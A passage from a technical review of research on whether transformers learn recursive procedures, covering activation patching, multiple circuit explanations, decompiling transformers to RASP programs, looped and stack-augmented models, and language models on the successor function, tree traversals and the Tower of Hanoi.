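Zhang and colleagues say their method replaces a clean activation with a corrupted one, but the procedure they describe restores the clean activation in place of the corrupted one. Restoring one head at a time would miss heads that matter only in combination, which may partly explain why patching the encoder's heads had so little effect. Each layer also adds its output to the vector it receives, so the altered token still reaches later layers when only one head is restored.

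The paper reports that patching did not reveal the full circuit for the traversals, and it reports no patching on the successor models.

Patching is also hard to apply to a long output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a network produces one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains difficult to analyse. Because a traversal spans many tokens, Zhang and colleagues tested separate points in the output, which shows what matters at each point but not how the model gets from one to the next.

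### From predictions to a procedure

The case for a reconstructed algorithm often takes this form:

1. The algorithm implies certain outputs, including certain mistakes.
2. The network produces those outputs.
3. No other plausible procedure would produce them.
4. So the network implements the algorithm.

For the natural-order successor, the first premise is partly true, because the algorithm implies that all-ones numbers come out wrong but not what the wrong answer will be. The second premise is true of the failures that Zhang and colleagues describe. The third premise is the weakest and usually goes unstated.

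Here is a rival procedure that never looks for the last `X0`:

- Write `01` first.
- For each later digit of the input, write its opposite if every digit to its right is `X1`. Otherwise, copy it.
- Stop at the last position of the input.

The rival algorithm correctly turns 1011 into 1100. It also reproduces the models' typical mistake, turning seven (`01 X1 X1`) into four (`01 X0 X0`). Unlike the reconstructed algorithm, it explains the initial `01`. If we had only the outputs, we would have some reason to prefer the rival.

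A perturbation can separate the two. Take the earlier example of 1000011, in which the second digit of the output gets the fourth digit's position code. The rival decides each digit separately, so it writes the fifth digit's value in third place and then returns to the normal values:

| Case | Output |
|---|---|
| No change to the codes | `01 X0 X0 X0 X1 X0 X0` |
| Change, if each digit depends only on its own place | `01 X0 X1 X0 X1 X0 X0` |
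| Change, if the ending continues once it has begun | `01 X0 X1 X0 X0 X0 X0` |

Zhang and colleagues report that the model wrote an `X1` followed by `X0`s, which fits the last row and counts against the rival. The published pseudocode doesn't specify what should happen after a changed code, so the experiment also adds a detail to the reconstruction. Something in the network must keep the model writing the ending, perhaps the recursion head's attention to the token with the boundary's code.

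The best way to answer the objection about rival explanations is therefore to test an algorithm's steps as well as its outputs, by changing intermediate quantities and checking whether the parts the explanation mentions are sufficient by themselves. Quirke and colleagues did both for addition. Neither paper by Zhang and colleagues reports either test for the successor models, so their algorithms are much better supported as descriptions of how the decoder responds to changes than as complete accounts of the networks.

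### Many explanations of one network

Testing the steps may still leave more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check a great many candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the XOR of two bits. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as

- (*x* OR *y*) AND NOT (*x* AND *y*)
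- (*x* AND NOT *y*) OR (*y* AND NOT *x*)

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, a circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. A match counted as perfect if changing those neurons always had the effect the algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so intervention alone did not single out one algorithm.

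No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. The successor function should rule out more explanations because it has infinitely many inputs, but the networks that compute it are also much larger and allow more explanations to start with.

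Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if they all help to predict and control the network. This is reasonable as long as the explanations make the same predictions, but it doesn't help when two of them agree on every tested number and disagree on longer ones.

Some of the variety is in where a computation happens, which matters less for predicting errors than what the network computes. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, but they used common tokens to find some circuits and rare tokens to find others. The circuits had different connections, yet connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most groups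 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. They confirmed that in six of these transformers the rules relied on different parts of the network, and the tests distinguished the rules in all six.

The study also found that a common way of scoring circuits is too lenient because it keeps every outgoing connection of a selected part, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

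*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Calling a circuit "the" circuit for a task is therefore risky, even when it has passed every test.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models and found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident. Zhang and colleagues describe their natural-order model as uncertain between `X1` and `01` at the start of an all-ones number. If the 2026 finding also applies to small models, Zhang and colleagues' explanations may be least certain for these edge cases.

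### Simplified accounts on unfamiliar inputs

Any readable account of a network omits details that may matter only on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using two-layer transformers trained on 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The original models were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets and nearly perfect on new ones, but they were right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

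The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention, in one version by reducing the queries and keys to as few as four dimensions. The simplified model's predictions nearly matched the original's on familiar arrangements but differed considerably on new ones. The original still did well on the new arrangements, so anyone relying on the simplified model would have expected errors that the original did not make.

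Another version put all the attention on the highest-scoring position. It matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so it would have hidden some of the original's errors. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps between the original and simplified versions of larger models that predicted computer code, and suggest the gaps may be wider on more algorithmic tasks.

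Pseudocode for a successor model simplifies it by replacing graded attention with exact conditions, so the pseudocode may describe a more reliable procedure than the one the network carries out. This is probably true of the low-learning-rate models, which followed the reconstructed algorithm less consistently on long sequences. The pseudocode therefore needs testing at the lengths and depths where predictions are wanted.

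### Turning a trained transformer into a program

Researchers who write pseudocode by hand have to guess which experiments to run. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for producing a program from a trained network's weights. Huang also led the work proving part of the RASP conjecture, which links the existence of short programs to generalization on longer inputs.

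Each transformer layer adds to the vectors it receives, so the final vectors are sums of contributions that took different paths through the network. The method begins with an exact translation of the network that gives each path its own variable. Many of these variables refer directly to tokens or positions, which makes them easier to interpret than the network's internal vectors.

The translation is exact only if the network can do without layer normalisation, which rescales each vector according to how spread out its numbers are. The method replaces this with a fixed scaling, which works only if the change barely affects the network's behaviour.

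The resulting program can be very long. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a model with one layer and four heads produced a program of 56 lines, and a model with four layers of four heads produced one of 16,201,616 lines. The next step replaces parts of the program with constants, using a training objective that rewards both agreement with the original model and a smaller program. This reduced both programs to equivalent three-line versions.

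Finally, the method tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position". Huang, Bakalova and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of random inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program and the model make the same prediction at every position on which the model was trained. Because the program is compared with the model's predictions rather than the correct answers, it has to reproduce the model's mistakes too.

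One extracted program copies lists that have no repeated tokens. It records which token came before each position, then finds the position that follows the token it has just written and writes the token there. When copying 14, 23, 6, 9, for example, it writes 6 after 23 because 6 follows 23 in the input.

Another program handles one kind of bracket, nested up to four deep. It uses uniform attention to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far:

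| Next symbol | When the program allows it |
|---|---|
| Opening bracket | fewer than four brackets are open |
| Closing bracket | at least one bracket is open |
| End of string | no brackets are open |

An attention map would show none of this. The program also shows that training can produce a counting procedure for brackets, at least when nesting is shallow and the model must predict which symbols may come next. Inorder traversal would need such a procedure and more.

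### Which models decompile

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained small decoder-only transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on lengths up to 150. For the best model on each task, the results were:

| Tasks | Generalized to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

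The eight successes on algorithmic tasks were sorting, counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, two versions of finding the majority bit, and three kinds of copying in which either single tokens or pairs of neighbouring tokens do not repeat. The three failures were copying with repeats, parity and binary addition. The addition model got only 50% of sums right even at the training lengths, so its problem was not just generalization.

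The link between generalization and short programs is strong but imperfect. The researchers trained ten models from different random starting points on each of the eight successful tasks. On one version of the majority task, none of the ten generalized, yet two could be decompiled into short programs. On copying without repeated pairs, all ten generalized, but only seven could be decompiled.

These repeated runs also show that models trained on the same task can differ in structure while following the same procedure, though sometimes their procedures differ too. Pruning the ten models that found the most frequent symbol left seven different computation graphs, but the method turned all of them into the same program. For the seven models that copied strings without repeated pairs, it produced four different programs.

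### The models whose errors one wants to predict

A decompiled program would be most useful for a model that makes errors, but such models can seldom be decompiled. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues looked more closely at six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but did poorly at lengths from 101 to 150, where five got nothing right and the sixth got 50.8% right.

When the program had to match the model only at the training lengths, three of the six models could be decompiled. The other three still could not, although they answered almost perfectly at those lengths. The three successful programs did not match their models on longer inputs, so they could not explain the models' errors on those inputs.

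The researchers conclude that such models probably rely on tangled heuristics that can't be written as a short program. The decompilation failures could also come from the method, which requires layer normalisation to be replaceable. The researchers therefore repeated the pruning with the original layer normalisation and found that most of the models that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. This supports their conclusion, but decompilation also failed for five of the 14 languages on which models generalized, so a failed decompilation, like a failed probe, is weak evidence that a model has no simple algorithm.

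The successor models may be an exception because their best-understood errors have a simple cause. All-ones numbers occur within the training lengths, and the natural-order models treat them like any other number. One short procedure that lacks a case for all-ones numbers can therefore describe both the right answers and most of the wrong ones, which is why Zhang and colleagues could account for 91% of failures at one learning rate. The inorder models fail much more broadly, and no one has found a comparable description of their errors.

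The 90% criterion would be far too loose to confirm such a description. If a model fails only on the all-ones numbers, a program that always gives the correct successor matches the model on 99.99% of the largest training set but predicts none of the model's errors. Confirming the description would require scoring the program separately on the inputs the model gets wrong.

No one has reported decompiling a successor model, and the current method applies only to decoder-only networks, which excludes the models Zhang and colleagues trained. One could train a decoder-only model on the same numbers and decompile it at the training lengths, giving extra weight to all-ones numbers during pruning. The model's behavior on longer numbers would probably be harder to explain, because adding one to a number requires copying with repeats, one of the tasks on which decompilation failed.

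## Training on one reduction step and repeating it

The successor models had to turn a complete input into a complete answer, with no intermediate results in their training data. An alternative is to train a network on a single reduction step and have an ordinary program run it repeatedly until nothing is left to rewrite. The network then has much less to learn, but the program handles part of the recursion.

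### One step of the successor

Written as string replacements, the successor's rules turn `S X1 X1 01`, the call on seven, into `X0 X0 X0 01` in three steps, with the marker `S` moving right until it disappears. Each step can be a separate training example. The first pairs the input `S X1 X1 01` with the output `X0 S X1 01`.

Zhang et al. (2024) trained encoder-decoder transformers with one or two layers on such steps, in both digit orders. On test inputs 18 to 20 symbols longer than any in training, the models were more than 99% accurate at every recursion depth.

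Seven is one of the all-ones numbers that the natural-order models always got wrong, usually by leaving the output one token short. With the marker, the input `S X1 X1 01` has four tokens, the same number as the answer. The marker also shows how far the carry has reached, so the network doesn't have to find the end of a run of ones. In either digit order, a step changes only two neighbouring tokens.

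The rare case is still rare when the work is split into steps. The numbers from 1 to 131,072 take 262,126 steps in total, and only 17 of those steps use the rule for `S 01`. If the training steps came from these numbers, the improvement must be due to the easier format.

The network still has to copy the rest of the string at each step, which should be hard at new lengths according to the theory of Huang and colleagues. The two results don't conflict, because the theory covers decoder-only transformers, and handling 20 extra symbols doesn't show that the network can handle every length.

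Small error rates matter more when a program repeats the step. If each step were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, a 35-step reduction would be right only about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the accuracy as perfect, so the real error rate may be much lower. But they tested only single steps, not the loop they proposed, in which the network works on its own earlier outputs.

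### A one-layer construction

Zhang and colleagues also sketch how a single transformer layer could carry out a step:

1. Attention at each position fetches the token just before it, so the position holds a pair of neighbouring tokens.
2. If the first token of the pair is `S`, the feed-forward network replaces the pair. Otherwise it leaves the pair alone.
3. A further check determines whether any `S` remains.

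For the first part, each position's code is a list of zeros with a 1 at that position. The query at position *i* is the code for position *i* − 1, and each key is the code for its own position. The dot product is therefore 1 for the previous token and 0 for every other. With a large enough scaling factor, nearly all the attention goes to the previous token.

The printed list of replacements contains two slips:

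| Pair | Replacement the rules require | Replacement in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| `S X0` | a blank, then `X1` | a blank, then `X1` |
| `S X1` | `X0 S` | `X1 S` |
| `S 01` | `X0 01` | `X1 01` |

Followed literally, the printed version turns seven into `X1 X1 X1 01`, which is fifteen.

Another problem with the sketch is its causal mask, which gives each position access only to itself and earlier tokens. The position that holds `S` must become either `X0` or a blank, depending on the next token. Giving each position access to both of its neighbours solves this. `S` then becomes a blank if the next token is `X0`, and `X0` otherwise. The token after `S` changes from `X1` to `S` or from `X0` to `X1`, or stays the same if it is `01`.

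If a layer works at every length, a program that reuses it can make any number of calls, while a stack of such layers can make only a fixed number.

### What the program supplies

In this design, the network learns to find `S`, choose a rule and copy everything else. The program puts `S` at the start, feeds each output back in and stops when the output no longer contains `S`. The training data also include intermediate strings, which the original input-output pairs lacked and which someone has to produce by running the correct rules.

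The designers therefore build in the recursion, and the model learns only the single step. This split could still be useful, especially for tree traversals, where models learned a single inorder step well but failed at the whole traversal.

### Expressions nested more deeply than in training

The successor's marker shows where the next step should happen. A nested expression has no marker, so a network must also find a part it can evaluate.

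*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (Zhiyuan He, 2026) first tested a transformer that had to give the final value directly. The model used the GPT-2 design and was trained on Boolean expressions with at most five operations. Each operator comes after its inputs, with `+` for OR, `*` for AND and `-` for NOT, so `1 0 +` means "1 OR 0". An expression's length is its number of operations, and its depth is its number of nesting levels.

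Some of the accuracies were as follows, where guessing would give 50%:

| Depth | 5 operations | 6 operations | 8 operations | 10 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 86% | 66% | 80% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 56% | 62% |
| 6 | not possible | 64% | 53% | 54% |
| 7 | not possible | not possible | 53% | 51% |

Zhiyuan He concludes that an expression's depth hurts accuracy far more than its length does. The average correlation with accuracy was −0.92 for depth, among expressions of equal length, and only −0.21 for length, among expressions of equal depth.

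These correlations exaggerate the contrast. At depth 5, which training included, accuracy fell from 98% to 56% as the number of operations rose from five to eight. For longer expressions it stayed fairly close to chance, which weakens the correlation with length. Each correlation with depth is also calculated from only three or four points. An expression with more than five levels must have more than five operations, so the test has no cases that are new in depth alone. Depth matters at a given length, but the model also fails on expressions that are only slightly longer than its training examples.

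The shallow training data are a more likely cause of the drop in accuracy on deeper expressions than the number of layers. The paper attributes the drop to the number of layers, on the grounds that each layer can resolve one level of nesting. In a six-layer model, the right answer did tend to appear in later layers when the expression was deeper. But models with four and eight layers lost accuracy at almost the same rate, and differed by at most one percentage point at every depth up to 10. If the number of layers were the main limit, the eight-layer models should have stayed accurate at greater depths than the four-layer models.

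### Locating a part and replacing it

Zhiyuan He's remedy uses two networks in a loop. The first, the locator, marks the end of each part that is ready to evaluate. A program cuts the expression at those marks, and the second network, the replacer, rewrites each piece. The program then joins the pieces and starts again. On a three-level expression, this should give:

```
start          1 1 + 1 0 + 0 - * +
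first pass     1 1 1 * +
second pass    1 1 +
third pass     1
```

On the first pass, the locator should mark the ends of `1 1 +`, `1 0 +` and `0 -`. The replacer turns each of these expressions into `1` and copies the remaining `* +`.

The program also reverses each piece before the replacer reads it, so that the part to evaluate comes first, and it reverses the replacer's output afterward. This made the replacer considerably more accurate.

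The study compared the loop with a direct transformer in three domains, after training on expressions with at most five levels. Values are four-bit truth tables in the propositional logic task and three-digit numbers in the arithmetic task, where the model drops any further digits.

| Domain | Greatest depth tested | Direct transformer | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 12 | 51.8% at depth 12 | 66.7% at depth 12 |
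| Propositional logic | 10 | less accurate than the loop | slower decline |
| Arithmetic | 10 | near 0% by depth 8 | slower decline |

Zhiyuan He plots the remaining results without giving exact figures.

The loop helps, but 66.7% is modest when guessing gives 50%. If a run that goes wrong still ends on the right digit half the time, only about a third of the runs at depth 12 were correct at every step.

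A loop without the locator, in which a single network rewrote the whole expression on each pass, did much worse. Its accuracy on Boolean expressions fell to zero by depth 8. This is worse than guessing, probably because a damaged expression may never reduce to a single digit.

The networks learned which parts were ready, what their values were and how to copy the rest. The designers supplied the loop, the cutting and joining, and the order of work. They also stopped every run after 12 passes because they knew no test expression was deeper than that.

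### A tiny transformer for circuits

*Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) builds much more of the procedure into the network. It uses a universal transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, with each output as the next input. The model evaluates expressions as circuits, in which the results of some operations are the inputs to others. It needs a pair of brackets around every operation.

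Each pass begins by finding the most deeply nested parts. The model counts opening brackets minus closing ones from the left, and closing brackets minus opening ones from the right. It then takes the larger count at each position. For (1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0), with an outer pair of brackets, the counts are:

```
token             (  (  1  OR 0  )  AND (  NOT 0  )  )
from the left     1  2  2  2  2  1  1   2  2   2  1  0
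from the right    0  1  2  2  2  2  1   1  2   2  2  1
larger count      1  2  2  2  2  2  1   2  2   2  2  1
```

The two runs of 2s are the parts ready to evaluate. In each run, attention adds the vectors for the inputs to the vector for the operator. The feed-forward network looks up the value for that sum, and the value replaces the run. Everything outside the two runs stays the same. The model stops when no brackets remain.

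Ito and colleagues first set all the weights by hand except those of the feed-forward network, which they trained to reproduce a table of Boolean operations. They proved that each pass preserves the value of the expression and reduces its depth by one, so an expression of any depth *d* takes exactly *d* passes.

They then trained the same design from random weights on expressions of depth 1 and 2. The examples gave only the value of each whole expression, but at depth 1 this is the result of a single step. The trained models were right on every test expression from depth 3 to depth 30, with 100 tests at each depth:

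| Task | Trainable parameters | Training runs that converged | Accuracy at depths 3 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 280 | 9 of 10 | 100% |
| Arithmetic modulo 10 | 924 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Nested list operations, such as maximum and median | 4,416 | 9 of 10 | 100% |

The longest test expression had more than 41,000 tokens.

In training, the model learned to count an opening bracket as +1, a closing bracket as −1 and any other token as 0, the same values as in the hand-set version. It also learned the table of operations and suitable attention weights, which often differed from the hand-set ones. But the design supplied the running counts, the selection of the deepest parts, the loop and the stopping rule. The tree-traversal models of Zhang and colleagues had no built-in counter of this kind.

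Ito and colleagues also trained ordinary looped transformers on the same bracketed expressions and told them how many passes to make. Without the rest of the design, the brackets and the loop were not enough for the models to generalize reliably to depth 3. Among the runs that learned depths 1 and 2, accuracy at depth 3 fell to between 10% and 23% on arithmetic, where guessing gives 10%, and to between 50% and 61% on Boolean expressions.

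The design also restricts which functions the model can learn. Attention adds up the tokens in each part without recording their order, so the model cannot distinguish 5 − 3 from 3 − 5. Ito and colleagues assume that order does not matter, which rules out the subtraction and implication in Zhiyuan He's tasks. The model does not directly support long addition with carries. A perfect score on expressions with 30 levels therefore doesn't mean the same design could learn the binary successor from ordinary strings of digits.

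### Adding a stack

A stack could let a network return to unfinished work without rewriting the whole input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StackTrans*, added one between the layers of a transformer (the first author is not the Zhang of the successor studies). At each token, the model assigns probabilities to three actions: push the current vector onto the stack, pop the top vector off, or do nothing. It then blends the three results. If *h* is the current vector, the new top of the stack is

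new top = *p*_push · *h* + *p*_pop · (second item) + *p*_nothing · (old top)

Blending the actions lets ordinary training adjust their probabilities, which would be harder if the model had to choose a single action. The model also reads a weighted average of the whole stack, because reading only the top item made training unstable.

The stack helped on some tasks but not on others:

| Task | Ordinary transformer | With a stack |
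|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 55% | 100% |
| Stack manipulation | 53% | 92% |
| Modular arithmetic | 30% | 60% |
| Binary addition | 48% | 48% |

The designers supplied the stack and its three actions, and the model learns during training when to push and pop. The stack has a fixed size and loses anything that overflows, so it can't support unlimited depth.

The later conference version is titled *Recursive Transformer*. A stack can store unfinished calls, but a network with a stack may not use it to apply the same procedure to smaller inputs. Showing that it does would require examining what a trained model puts on its stack. Inorder traversal would be a good test, but the study does not include it.

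### Models that call themselves

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gave a language model special tokens for calling itself. When the model writes a call, a program pauses the model and starts a fresh copy on the subproblem. The copy may make further calls. When it finishes, the program adds only its answer to the caller's text, and the caller continues.

This is close to Börger and Schewe's definition of recursion, with separate copies, callers that wait, and answers that return to them. The program provides all of this. The model learns from training examples that show when to make a call, what to put in it and how to use the answer.

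In one experiment, a 4-layer transformer that calls itself was trained to reproduce complete searches through positions in Go on a 4 × 4 board, each proving whether a player can force a win. Identical networks were trained on the same searches written as a single long text, known as a chain of thought. On searches like those in training, the self-calling model reproduced 91.8% exactly, and the chain-of-thought networks reproduced 73.4%. On searches longer than those in training, the figures were 38.5% and 1.0%.

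Much of this difference doesn't show in the final answers alone. On positions like those in training, the chain-of-thought model gave the right result 96.9% of the time, but its search was also a valid proof only 81.6% of the time. For the self-calling model, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. Since there are only two possible results, a model can often reach the right one through a shortcut or a faulty search.

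In another experiment, a pretrained model learned to solve logic puzzles by setting one variable per call. It solved 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones. On hard puzzles, which were not in its training data, it scored 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a related system that keeps a long input in a Python program and lets a language model write code to examine it and send parts of it to further model calls. The paper mainly uses existing models, with only small experiments in training them for this task. Again, the surrounding software makes the recursive calls possible.

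A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests whether separating the calls helps the model learn. It compares two models trained on the same recursive calculations. One receives only the text of the current call, while the other receives everything written so far. With enough data, the second model matches the first on problems like those in training. But on calculations modestly longer than those, its accuracy collapses, while the first model remains accurate.

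The extra text makes shortcuts possible. For example, if an inner call returns the same value as the final answer throughout the training data, a model that still has that value in its text can learn to copy it. Copying fails when the two values differ. A model that receives only the current call's text cannot use this shortcut.

An ordinary transformer could also learn to ignore the extra text. Yang and colleagues proved that it can reproduce the separate calls with a constant number of extra layers and a constant-factor increase in parameters. But a learner biased toward simple rules will learn a shortcut instead if the shortcut is simpler and fits the training data. Yang and colleagues also proved that such a learner can be perfect on complete calculations like those in training and still fail on one of their subproblems alone.

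## Pretrained language models on recursive tasks

Unlike the small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch, a pretrained language model has already processed a lot of text, often including recursive programs. This might make a recursive rule easier to learn, or it might make it harder, for example if the model treats `01` as an ordinary number.

### Fine-tuning on the successor function

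Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a new task. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the successor pairs they had used for their small networks. They again added random padding. Without it, the models did badly on long numbers, although their pretraining had included much longer texts.

The paper plots the results without exact figures, but describes how the models compared:

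| Model | Main difference from T5-small | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ByT5-small | reads single bytes instead of pieces of words | better than T5-small |
| CodeT5-small | pretraining on code | better overall |
| GPT-2 | has only a decoder | near-perfect in training, but generalized worse than the T5 models |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that processing text as bytes helps a model disregard the usual meanings of tokens such as `X`, `0` and `1`. They attribute CodeT5's success to the nested, tree-like structure of programs.

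Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate either cause. ByT5-small has about five times as many parameters as T5-small. CodeT5 has a tokenizer made for code, so its advantage may come partly from how it splits the input. The comparison also lacks randomly initialized versions of the same models, which are needed to measure how much pretraining contributes. A two-layer network already does well on this task without pretraining.

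Reverse order was still easier than natural order after pretraining. No one has reconstructed the algorithms that the fine-tuned models learned, so they may use the same shortcuts.

### Prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in this way, with ten successor examples per prompt. Some prompts gave only the answers. Others gave a full trace of the reduction steps, with brackets around the part still to process. For eleven in reverse order, a trace looks like this:

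```
(X1 X1 X0 01) = X0 (X1 X0 01) = X0 X0 (X0 01) = X0 X0 X1 01
```

GPT-4's first answer was right this often:

| Examples in the prompt | Natural order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive numbers from one, answers only | 20% | 20% |
| Consecutive numbers, full traces | 30% | 45% |
| Consecutive numbers, full traces, renamed symbols | 20% | 30% |
| Random numbers, full traces | 10% | 0% |

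Traces improved GPT-4's scores in both orders. Renaming the symbols lowered them, which suggests that GPT-4 benefited somewhat from its familiarity with binary numbers. The differences are small, however. Every score is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 questions per setting, and the gap between 30% and 45% would then be three questions.

GPT-4's most common error was failing to stop after changing an `X0` to `X1`. Zhang and colleagues put this at 71%, which appears to be its share of GPT-4's errors. In the trace above, a model that didn't stop would treat the final `01` as another call and write `X0 X0 X1 X0 01`, which is twenty instead of twelve.

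Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to state the rules behind the examples. The stated rules were superficial and often failed to cover all the examples, even when the prompt included hints about the number and form of the rules. The researchers treat these rules as the program that the model then runs, which is risky because the model may produce its answers in a way the rules don't describe.

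### What the traversal scores measure

The tree tests used trees of depth 3 to 6. These are GPT-4's scores for its first answer on inorder traversal:

| Depth | No reduction | Single step reduction | Full reduction trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| 4 | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that writing out reductions made the models worse, yet several scores in the last two columns are higher than the score for no reduction. The paper does not define the columns. Presumably, the model writes the traversal directly under "no reduction" and writes every step under "full reduction trace". "Single step reduction" probably means that the model has to perform only one step. If so, the single-step scores are for a smaller task and can't show whether writing steps helps with the whole traversal.

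Compared with answering directly, writing the full trace helped slightly at depth 3 and hurt at depths 4 and 5. At depth 6, GPT-4 was right within five attempts on 40% of trees when it answered directly and on 20% when it wrote the full trace.

Even this comparison may understate accuracy with traces. On the successor task, the researchers checked the complete chain of steps. If they did the same for trees, they would have marked an answer wrong for one bad line even when the final list was right. A typical bad line put the root before the left subtree, as in preorder traversal.

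On preorder, the older GPT-3.5 showed the largest gap between answering directly and writing a full trace. At depth 6, it was right within five attempts on 95% of trees when it answered directly, and on 5% with a full trace. The small networks showed the same pattern, and the likely reason is again the shortcut of copying the values in order.

These scores are from models that are now several generations old. Zhiyuan He's accuracy figures on nested Boolean expressions don't describe current large models either, because they come from small networks trained only for that task.

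### Tower of Hanoi as a recursive function

Much of the later debate about whether language models can follow a recursive procedure has been about the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. The usual solution is structurally recursive in the number of disks:

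```
hanoi 0     from to spare = []
hanoi (n+1) from to spare =
    hanoi n from spare to ++ [disk n+1, from -> to] ++ hanoi n spare to from
```

This has the same form as inorder traversal, with a recursive call on each side of a single item. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves.

The puzzle also has an exact shortcut, which comes from adding one in binary. Count the moves in binary. The number of digits that change when the counter goes up by one is the number of the disk to move, with disk 1 the smallest. For three disks on pegs A, B and C:

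| Move | Counter | Digits that changed | Disk | From and to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 1 | A to C |
| 2 | 010 | 2 | 2 | A to B |
| 3 | 011 | 1 | 1 | C to B |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | 3 | A to C |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 | B to A |
| 6 | 110 | 2 | 2 | B to C |
| 7 | 111 | 1 | 1 | A to C |

In the Tower of Hanoi, each disk always moves round the pegs in the same direction, and disks of neighbouring sizes move in opposite directions, so the whole solution can be worked out without a recursive call. A correct list of moves therefore doesn't show that a model used recursion, and the same is true of correct answers for the successor function.

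### The reported collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but with eight or more disks its reasoning contained almost no correct solutions. All the reasoning models eventually fell to near-zero accuracy. As they approached that point, they wrote shorter reasoning, even though they were mostly well below their length limits.

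Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, which suggests that the difficulty was executing a long procedure rather than finding one.

They also report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. Because the solution is recursive, the first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are exactly the 10-disk solution, so a model that applied one procedure consistently would get equally far in both. Something about the larger puzzle must have changed how the model approached the same moves.

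### Was the answer too long?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. In a replication that Lawsen cites, a model stopped partway through and wrote that it was doing so "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also pointed out that some of the study's puzzles in a different task, River Crossing, have no solution.

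Length limits alone can't explain the Hanoi results. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a solution for about 12 disks, but most models failed before nine. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models stop early because they estimate their output limits incorrectly.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution. In a small number of trials, they did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens. The models could therefore write the recursive definition, a well-known textbook program, but writing it is a different skill from carrying it out. If a model can run code, an interpreter makes the recursive calls and the length of the solution hardly matters.

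Asking for the solution in short pieces is a better test of the length explanation. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only the next few moves, repeating this until it finished the puzzle or made a mistake. With ten trials per size, it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks onwards. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

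*BeyondBench* (2025) shows such a mistake by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which had to solve a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi without first writing any reasoning. It made legal moves up to move 22, then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It kept making illegal moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, though the shortest solution takes 127.

### How small errors can look like a collapse

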